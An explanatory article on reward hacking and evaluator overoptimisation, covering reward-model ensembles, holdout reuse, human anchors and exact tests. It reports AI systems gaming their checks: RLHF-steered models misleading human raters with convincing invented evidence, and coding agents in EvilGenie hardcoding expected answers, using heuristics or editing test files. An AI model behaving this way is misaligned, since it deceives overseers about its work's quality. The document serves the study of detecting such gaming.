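In the preference data, about 8% of the assistant's answers were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After steering, about half were lists, both with the full ensemble and with each of three of its five members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the text they shared with the original post also doubled. In a third task, which rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that can be wrong.

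Raters had preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, so every reward model could learn that longer was better. None of the models had been trained on summaries as long as the steered ones, and all of them apparently kept scoring longer summaries higher. A penalty for disagreement between models does nothing when all their scores rise together. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well when two answers are hard to tell apart, but not when an answer is far from the training data.

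Nobody rated how harmful these changes were, and a longer summary or a list is not always worse. The missing numbers are the clearest loss, since readers of a news summary usually want them. Still, such large departures from the preference data are unlikely to be improvements that raters asked for.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an ensemble was usually better than a single reward model, and Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to stop overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. Their ensembles worked well against errors that differed between proxies. In the other study, all the models shared some errors that came from the human preference data, and varying the pretraining seed did not remove them.

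### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, which Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab published in August 2026, gives a mathematical account of this limit. In its simplest version, all candidates answer the same prompt and every judge uses the same scale. Judge $j$ then gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is an error that every judge makes and $u_j$ is an error specific to that judge. The errors average zero over the candidates and are independent of one another.

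With $J$ judges, the mean score has an error of $c$ plus the average of the $u_j$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. Disagreement, the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, depends only on the judge-specific errors. The shared error raises or lowers every score equally, so it cancels when one subtracts the mean. The expected disagreement is

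$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Consider two panels of five judges, in which every judge has a total error variance of 1:

| Panel | Shared variance | Judge-specific variance | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Varied judges | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The judges in the first panel nearly always agree, but their mean is much less accurate. Low disagreement is reassuring only if we already know that the shared error is small.

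Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores can't supply this knowledge. Take any quantity $h$ that varies between answers and averages zero over the candidates. Now imagine a second world in which each answer's quality is $q + h$ and its shared error is $c - h$. Every judge's score is the same as before:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

Suppose that all five judges on a panel score answers with lists one point higher than answers without them. Lists might really make answers one point better, or they might make no difference and every judge might overrate them by one point. The scores would be the same in both cases, and so would any statistic calculated from them, including disagreement and the correlations between judges. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need either an assumption about how errors arise or information from outside the panel, such as human ratings or an exact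 test.

### How the error grows with the number of candidates

The theory also limits how far best-of-n can exploit the error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab write $K$ for the number of candidates. Let $z_k$ be the error in the mean score of candidate $k$, and assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. In mathematical terms, the average of $e^{\lambda z_k}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the disagreement penalty.)

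The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. For any positive $\lambda$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times that largest error is no more than the sum of all $K$ exponentials, whose average is at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives the bound

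$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement of the selected answer}] \le \sqrt{2v \log K}$$

For 100 candidates, the bound is about 2.9 points for the panel of similar judges and 1.6 for the panel of varied ones. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles $\log K$, which raises both bounds by only about 41%. On average, the selected answer's quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

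These are upper bounds, and the actual overstatement can be much smaller. In the best-of-100 example with one evaluator, the bound is about 3.0 and the actual overstatement is 1.77. The bound assumes that the errors average zero over the candidates and have few extreme values. It can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet these conditions after each step. Afrin and Shihab exclude training in which the generator and the evaluators change together, where the conditions may fail. Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem even when the evaluators are fixed. If steering turns half of the answers into lists and every evaluator overrates lists, the average error is no longer zero, and a bound calculated from the original candidates no longer applies.

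### An audit with five judges

To test these ideas on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab used 320 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, reserving 120 for the final test. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. Five reward models scored the answers, and the researchers evaluated all 31 panels they could form from the five. They measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, to avoid relying on another learned evaluator.

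Panels of all five judges selected a correct answer on only about three more problems per hundred than single judges did on average (a difference of 0.028, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.058). Averaging also reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's score by 0.107 on the researchers' common scale.

They then compared six ways of using the five judges, with all 32 candidates:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
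|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models hidden causes of shared error | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 10.8% |

No weighting rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The three rules that scored 10.8% each solved 13 of the 120 problems, and the mean solved 12. Perfect selection from the same candidates would have solved about 37%, so the choice of rule mattered far less than the errors that remained under every rule.

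The audit is too small to show that the rules are equally good. It covered one task and one weak generator, which answered only 3% of problems correctly, so results on a few problems could change the ranking. Afrin and Shihab also used 80 further problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on the selection error, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

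Most open-ended tasks have no exact answer, so researchers often measure quality with an outside reward model. An error in that model then looks like an error shared by the whole panel. If the outside model scores an answer one point too low, every judge appears to overrate that answer by an extra point. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean score was 0.625, a noisy outside measure raised the estimated variance to as much as 1.626.

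Two outside measures can solve this if their errors are independent. Estimating the judges' errors separately with each measure, then taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates, cancels the measures' own errors on average. In the simulation, this kept the estimate between 0.621 and 0.623.

The results were less clear in a separate experiment, where Afrin and Shihab compared two real outside reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality with independent errors should not be negatively correlated, so at least one of the models was probably a poor measure on the open-ended prompts, but the scores did not show which one.

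### Combining rewards for images

Developers of image generators often combine rewards that measure different things, such as attractiveness and the presence of the requested objects. This can prevent steering from improving one quality at the expense of another. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered an image generator with CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while a separate score for human preference fell by 4.4%. Including the preference score in the steering would penalize that fall.

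Ba and colleagues argue that combining rewards only partly suppresses gaming. They attribute some of the remaining gaming to using the same target score for every prompt. A good picture of a plain subject may never reach that target, so further steering encourages gaming. Their method instead sets targets for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores among images the generator has already produced.

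They also point out that average scores can hide conflicts between rewards, and propose counting the images that beat a baseline on every reward. With their method, 48% of images did so on two rewards and 17% on four. If each score rose or fell independently with equal probability, the figures would be 25% and about 6%. The count excludes images that improve on one reward but get worse on another, but it can still include images with flaws that none of the rewards detect. Their human evaluation, in which the method won nearly 80% of comparisons, is therefore better evidence that the images improved.

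Hong and colleagues found such a flaw when they fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator, with HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO. HPS alone led to garish colours and less accurate objects, and the scores collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO alone led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Steering with both was more stable and produced moderate gains on more measures, but the colours were still oversaturated, and the duplicated limbs and other defects described earlier remained.

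The researchers therefore built a detector for these defects. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure used the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images to reword the question over several rounds, keeping the wordings that best separated clean images from defective ones. The model's parameters were not changed. The detector's score is the probability that the model answers "no" rather than "yes".

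Hong and colleagues tested the detector on the 202 pairs of clean and defective images described earlier. It scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs, the defective image higher in 39, and both equally in 2, an accuracy of 80%. The best of the eight existing evaluators had reached 68%. However, they do not say whether they kept the images used for rewording out of these pairs. If the two sets overlapped, 80% probably overestimates the detector's accuracy on new images.

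In a second test, they added the detector to the steering objective and had GPT-4o score the resulting images. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro were:

| Steered with | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
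| HPS, Grounding DINO and the detector | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism when used alone, but using them together raised it slightly. Adding the detector raised realism further but made the images somewhat less attractive, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. On another benchmark, where two fine-tuned models scored the images, adding the detector to the same pair of rewards barely changed this generator's score (1.0152 with it, 1.0156 without).

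The evaluators in both benchmarks were learned models, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the steered images. The 202 human-labelled pairs show that the detector could find defects in images that had not been steered using its score. Once that score was part of the objective, steering could favour images with defects the detector missed, and its accuracy on steered images is unknown.

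## What happens when the held-out evaluator is used to make choices?

Developers who keep an evaluator out of the steering objective still steer with it if they use its scores to make choices. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model, saves 20 versions along the way, scores them all with a held-out reward model and publishes the version with the highest score. This is best-of-20 selection using the "held-out" reward model, applied to whole models instead of answers. The same thing happens when developers use held-out scores to set the guidance strength or to choose which of several methods to report in a paper. Even following the molecule studies' advice to stop steering once the control scores stop rising makes the stopping point depend on those scores.

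These choices are often sensible, since the chosen version may well be better than the others. But its held-out score will be too high on average, so the developer needs another measurement to find out how good it is.

### Choosing the best of 20 configurations

Suppose 20 configurations (combinations of settings such as guidance strength and training time) all produce outputs of equal true quality. Each configuration's held-out score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it contains some random noise. If this noise is independent and normally distributed, the configuration with the highest score will, on average, seem better than the average configuration by about 1.87 standard deviations of the noise, even though no configuration is better than any other.

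More prompts reduce this noise. If a configuration's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the winner's false lead is about 0.19. With 10,000 prompts, the false lead is about 0.02. Scoring every configuration on the same prompts also helps, because an unusually hard prompt then lowers all the scores.

Using more prompts does not reduce the evaluator's systematic errors. Suppose the evaluator overrates long answers and some configurations give longer answers than others. It will then overrate some configurations and underrate others, and we assume these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the winner's average lead over the other configurations' common quality when both kinds of error are present.

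| Prompts per configuration | Lead on the original prompts | Lead when rescored on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The true lead is zero in every row. With 100 prompts, half of the apparent lead disappears on new prompts, because half of it was noise. With 10,000 prompts, new prompts confirm nearly all of it. Reducing the noise has made it easier to pick out the configuration that the evaluator overrates most. (If the configurations did differ in quality, more prompts would also make the good ones easier to find.)

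Repeated selection can exploit systematic errors much further than a single comparison of the same size. Suppose the developer takes the winner, tries 20 variations of it, keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, and repeats this for ten rounds. Assume that true quality never changes, that there are enough prompts to remove the noise, and that each variation changes the evaluator's systematic error by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each round then adds about 0.19 to the overstatement, or about 1.9 in total. Comparing 200 unrelated configurations once would produce an overstatement of only about 0.27. Real errors are unlikely to build up so steadily, but a search that starts each round from the last winner can still go much further.

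### The reusable holdout

Researchers face a similar problem when they reuse test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings and deciding when to stop training among the common ways of reusing a holdout set, or test set. Researchers can easily correct for the number of questions if they fix them all in advance, but the correction fails when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

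They demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes whose correlations with the labels had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set because the selected attributes also correlated with the holdout labels by chance. By a rough calculation, these correlations averaged about 0.015 and added up to about 7.6 across the 500 attributes, against random variation with a standard deviation of about 22, which is enough for 63% accuracy.

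Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the researcher and the holdout set. The researcher asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average.
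3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the researcher's results hold up, the answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout set except that it agrees with the training set. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single holdout example. With $n$ holdout examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with $n$ if the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than $n^2$. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes informative, the researcher could still find a good classifier. These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover them.

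### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of competition leaderboards. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, teams submit predictions repeatedly and see how each submission scores on part of the test set. A team can raise its score without learning anything about the task. If the labels are yes or no, it can submit hundreds of lists of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them for each example. The vote combines the lists' small advantages over chance. With 4,000 hidden labels, 500 random lists should be enough for an apparent accuracy of about 58%.

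The Ladder shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes, so the team learns little about the hidden labels. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the error in the displayed best score is at most of order

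$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-guess attack can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with the number of submissions than the Ladder's error bound. In simulations, Blum and Hardt found that the attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

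*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) points out that tuning settings and stopping training early are forms of the same problem. A developer choosing among saved versions of a model could therefore have a script report a held-out score only when it beats the previous best by more than the margin.

### What carries over to an evaluator

A held-out check reuses both its prompts and its evaluator. Thresholdout and the Ladder address the reuse of prompts. They limit the effect of measurement noise by keeping the reported average close to the average the same evaluator would give over all prompts of that kind. If a reward model overrates long answers on every prompt, that average contains the full error, and neither method removes it.

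If Thresholdout uses the held-out evaluator's score as the holdout average, that evaluator's average on a separate set of prompts would be a better first guess than the proxy's score. Either would preserve the guarantee for the prompts, because Dwork and colleagues allow any first guess in place of the training average. But the proxy's and held-out evaluator's scores usually differ after steering, even without gaming, so starting from the proxy's score would use up some of the budget on nearly every question.

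A simpler argument from the same work applies to some of the evaluator's own errors. Suppose training an evaluator with a new seed and new data has a 0.1% chance of producing one that badly overrates any given configuration. If developers use its scores to choose among 20 configurations fixed in advance, the chance that it badly overrates the chosen one is at most 20 times as high, or 2%. Ten successive rounds with 20 options each allow about 10 trillion possible sequences of choices, so the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The argument also does not cover errors that every such evaluator would learn, for instance from the raters' shared biases, because the chance of those errors is 100% before anyone makes a choice.

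### Why reused test sets have held up

In practice, years of reuse have damaged test sets less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the original test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

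Reuse or harder images could have caused these drops. To separate the two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. If reuse were responsible, newer classifiers, which had benefited from more rounds of tuning, should have lost more of their advantage on the new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the newer classifiers' lead grew. One CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, while the best fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, which widened the gap between them from 4.9 points to 10.3. They also reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. These results are strong evidence that reuse was not the main cause, though they can't rule out a small effect common to all the classifiers.

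Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides its test data into a public part, used for leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winners. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores followed each other closely. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point. The exceptions had unusual test data. One had only 90 public examples, and another drew all its recordings from seven people.

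Blum and Hardt suggest a reason for such results. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

A learned evaluator may fare worse than a labelled test set because its errors are easier to exploit. A classifier can gain on ImageNet's test set without getting better at recognising objects only if it matches the hidden labels of particular images, and each accuracy score reveals very little about those labels. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, however, a developer may discover this from one comparison between a wordy configuration and a terse one, and the gain then applies to every prompt. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that real progress was easier than substantial overfitting in the competitions they studied. The opposite may be true with a learned evaluator, particularly when the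 outputs are already good.

New prompts would not expose the false gain, because the reward model would make the same mistakes on them. The results for test sets are therefore much less reassuring about reusing an evaluator than about reusing prompts.

### Reuse across a research community

Researchers who never select on a held-out score may still rely on choices that others made with the same evaluator. PickScore is the held-out metric in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, but Yan and colleagues use it as the steering target in some experiments and hold it out in others. In one experiment, they removed parts of their method, SGPO, and measured how long each variant took to reach a PickScore of 22.2. The full method took 6.59 hours, compared with 10.41 for the method it builds on. If comparisons like this guided SGPO's design, PickScore had already influenced the method before it was used as a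 held-out check.

The same thing can happen across papers. Suppose one group publishes a training method because it raises PickScore. Another group adopts the method, steers with a different reward model and reports PickScore as held out. The second group has done nothing wrong, but the method became popular partly because it produces whatever PickScore overrates. If papers with rising held-out scores are also more likely to be published, publication adds another round of selection.

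*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses a similar problem, in which one participant enters a competition under several accounts. Under the Ladder, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that learn from each other's results resemble such a participant, except that more test data would not correct PickScore's systematic errors.

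Neither of the two image papers measures how much this reuse inflates scores. A study modelled on Recht and colleagues' could do so by applying older and newer steering methods to the same image generator and having new raters compare the pictures. If the same rise in PickScore came with a smaller improvement in ratings for newer methods than for older ones, reuse would be a likely cause.

### Giving each evaluator one role

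Developers can avoid most of these problems by using three evaluators. The first supplies the proxy score used for steering. Developers use the second to choose the stopping point, the settings and the method. They use the third only for the final score, running it once on the chosen version and the unsteered model, with prompts not used earlier. Kaggle divides these roles similarly among training data, public scores and private scores.

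The developers should select the final evaluator and its prompts before they see any results, and report its score whatever it is. If a disappointing score leads them to change the settings and score the model again, they have used the final evaluator to make a choice, and they need a new evaluator for the final score.

The final evaluator should also share as few errors as possible with the other two. In the example with 20 equal configurations and 10,000 prompts, the choosing evaluator overrated the winner by about 0.19. If the final evaluator's systematic errors are equally large and correlate at 0.5 with the choosing evaluator's, it will overrate the winner by about 0.09, even though nobody has used its scores before.

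Developers who have only two evaluators can make choices without the held-out one by fixing the settings in advance and stopping at a preset KL divergence or proxy score, much as Passaro and colleagues took the first saved version to reach a target. If developers have already used the held-out scores to choose, they should say how many configurations they compared and rescore the winner on new prompts. Rescoring removes the noise but not the evaluator's systematic errors.

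## What can check the held-out evaluator?

Even a final evaluator that nobody has used for steering or making choices can share systematic errors with the other evaluators. To find such errors, researchers need an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the evaluators under test. The main anchors are human ratings, exact tests and laboratory measurements. Researchers can also edit outputs in controlled ways and see whether the evaluator responds as it should. All of these take more effort than running another reward model, and all can be wrong.

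### How many human comparisons are enough?

In a blind pairwise comparison, a rater sees a steered and an unsteered output for the same prompt, without knowing which is which, and picks the one that is better on the quality the proxy is meant to measure. The order should be random, in case raters favour whatever they see first. Researchers should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good selects on noise.

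Small gains take a surprising number of comparisons to detect. With $n$ independent comparisons, the measured win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Under the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the true win rate must be about 2.8 standard errors away from 50%. If $\delta$ is the true lead over 50%, the number needed is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

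| True win rate | Equivalent lead in Bradley–Terry points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | about 200 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 52% | 0.08 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.04 | about 19,600 |

With 1,000 comparisons per test, the GLIDE study could reliably detect a win rate of about 54.4%, but not one of 52%. If careless raters cast a third of the votes at random, a true win rate of 60% shrinks to about 56.7%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it rises from about 200 to 440. Several ratings of the same pair are not independent, so it is usually better to spend the budget on more prompts than on repeat ratings.

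### When steered outputs mislead the raters

More comparisons do not help if the raters make the same mistakes as the proxy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers steered it by reinforcement learning with either a specialised reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this proxy to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

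For each task, raters judged outputs from the steered and unsteered models on 250 questions. The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes. The raters didn't know which model had written an output, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct judgements, up to $3 for a reading question and $9 for a program. At $3 each, 4,900 judgements would cost nearly $15,000.

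| Task and proxy | Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before steering | Wrong outputs accepted after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters' approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the reading task, the steered model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. The error rate rose for at least 71% of raters in every setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

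Other researchers dispute how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, though they describe their own empirical evidence as partial. Their criticism weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on the finding that matters for a human anchor, since people did accept more of the wrong outputs, regardless of how the model learned to write them.

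The raters also worked under difficult conditions. Before steering, they misjudged about 41% to 43% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correct answers for that dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can do much better when they have time to read. Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable raters.

Satisfaction ratings may be especially easy to raise without improving accuracy. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, weasel words also increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by about 4.2%. An evaluator trained to predict satisfaction could reward such answers, and raters asked only about their satisfaction might confirm its score.

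Researchers can measure how often raters accept faulty outputs by mixing outputs with known errors into the rating task. The errors should come from the steered model, because raters who catch most of the unsteered model's mistakes may still miss the more convincing ones that steering has produced.

### Hidden tests for code

For some tasks, an exact test can replace the rater's judgement. For example, programmers check code by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they know. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) may keep revising its program until it passes all the tests the agent can see, which makes those tests a proxy. Hidden tests then serve as the held-out check.

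Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, measured how well this works on 154 hard problems from programming contests. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gave the rest to three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The agents could see and edit the test files, so they could cheat by writing the expected answers directly into their programs. They could also use a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the general problem, such as solving small inputs by brute force and returning the same answer for all large ones.

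The tests were sound on 145 problems. The table counts the programs that passed every visible test on those problems. It excludes six runs in which Gemini CLI deleted or edited a test file but still wrote a correct program.

| Type of program | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Expected answers written into the code | 0 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |

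The hidden tests caught both programs that contained expected answers, but only half of the heuristics. Claude Code wrote the three heuristics that passed both sets. They passed because the original tests covered the possible inputs poorly, and the hidden tests were a random part of the same collection, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones, like two halves of a preference dataset. To expose these programs, someone would have had to write new tests for inputs that the existing ones did not cover.

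The other nine problems had faulty tests or tests that rejected some valid answers, and the agents cheated far more often on them. Eight of the programs that passed the visible tests for these problems involved cheating, and five of those eight failed a hidden test. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these involved cheating, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test is therefore a good reason to read the program, but it doesn't prove that the agent gamed the tests.

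Gabor and colleagues got better results by having a language model read and classify each program. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But people reviewed only the programs that at least one automatic check had flagged, plus a sample of the others, so they probably wouldn't have counted a case that every check missed. Hidden tests cost less to run than a language-model judge, and misleading comments in a program don't affect their results. Their main limitation is that most writing and images have no exact test.

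### Laboratory measurements

Protein designers can check their evaluators against physical experiments. To find a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell, designers commonly select candidates with structure predictors. These networks predict how two proteins fit together and give a confidence score for each prediction. A laboratory can then make the selected proteins and measure whether they bind to the target.

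*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* collected laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets and repeated the structure predictions with several networks. The most useful score was ipSAE, which measures AlphaFold3's confidence in the contact between a design and its target. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a commonly used alternative. Average precision is calculated by taking the share of designs that bound among those ranked at or above each binder, then averaging those shares. A random ranking gives roughly the share of all designs that bind. Performance varied by target.

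*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) re-examined 3,532 of these designs, of which 391 had bound. AlphaFold3 had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors reached 0.66. Anthropic's language model Claude then used those three predictors to develop and rank new designs. Two independent laboratories made and tested 1,320 of them, and 354 bound.

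On the new designs, the three steering predictors had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.57 for a combination of seven other predictors and 0.31 for a random ranking. Both groups were informative about binding. The steering predictors may have done worse partly because nearly all the tested designs had already scored well on them, which left less variation to predict from. The difference is small, and the seven other predictors were not strictly held out, because Claude's instructions allowed it to use some of them as substitutes.

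The scores were much less useful for anticipating complete failure. None of the 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, while 54 of the 90 designs for the growth factor VEGF-A bound to their target. The median scores on the steering predictors were 0.68 to 0.70 for MBP and the other two least successful targets and 0.72 for VEGF-A, so only the experiments revealed the difference. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* used a similar AlphaFold3-based check, which also had a high false-positive rate when researchers compared it with earlier laboratory results.

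A second predictor can still catch a serious mistake. In *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, an antibody fragment designed against the coronavirus attached to the right place but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, released after the design work, predicted the orientation observed in the laboratory. With that prediction, the designers would have rejected the fragment before testing it. This is one favourable case found in hindsight, so it can't show how often such a check would help.

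Laboratory results have errors too. The two laboratories in Shanehsazzadeh's study agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. They attached the proteins to their sensors in different ways, and some apparent binding was an artefact of the instrument. One further target clumped together during the tests, making the results for all 120 of its designs unusable. Running two different assays helps for the same reason as using two different evaluators, but it adds to the cost of laboratory testing, which *ProtDBench* describes as slow and expensive. *ProtDBench* also notes that studies which rely on predictors instead are hard to compare because they use different predictors and thresholds.

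Designers also need more than binding. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* found sequence features associated with whether cells could produce a design, which structural scores alone had not captured. Researchers who build binders into engineered immune cells need the cells to work as a treatment, but *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* points out that there has been little guidance on designing for effectiveness beyond binding. A laboratory assay can therefore become a proxy too if designers steer towards it for long enough.

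### Testing an evaluator with controlled edits

Researchers can look for an evaluator's errors without a second evaluator by editing the text it scores. The score should hardly change after a style edit, which changes only the presentation, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list with the same facts. It should fall sharply after a content edit that replaces a correct medicine dose with a dangerous one and keeps the presentation the same.

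Suppose an answer scores 2.0, the same answer with bullets scores 2.9, and the same answer with the wrong dose scores 1.8. The bullets add 0.9 points and the dangerous error removes only 0.2, so an answer with both would probably score above the original. Steering could exploit this even if the evaluator is accurate on ordinary comparisons.

The same edits can show how much of a gain depends on style. If steering raised the average score by 1.2 points, and turning the steered model's lists back into paragraphs lowers it by 0.5, the format accounts for about 0.5 points of the gain. People still have to judge whether the lists deserved the higher score. Rewriting an answer can also change its score for reasons unrelated to format, so researchers should compare each edited answer with a neutral rewrite that keeps the style and content.

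There is little good evidence on how reliably such tests detect gaming during steering. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six automatic detectors on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. It reported that 78.4% of the flagged episodes really involved hacking (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7% of the hacking episodes (recall). A later version, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, attributes the same figures to stress tests based on controlled changes. But the original detectors worked differently. One compared the proxy reward with the true reward, and another tracked the correlation between them. Both need a measure of true quality, which is missing in most uses of a held-out evaluator, so the figures are weak evidence of how well controlled changes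 detect gaming.

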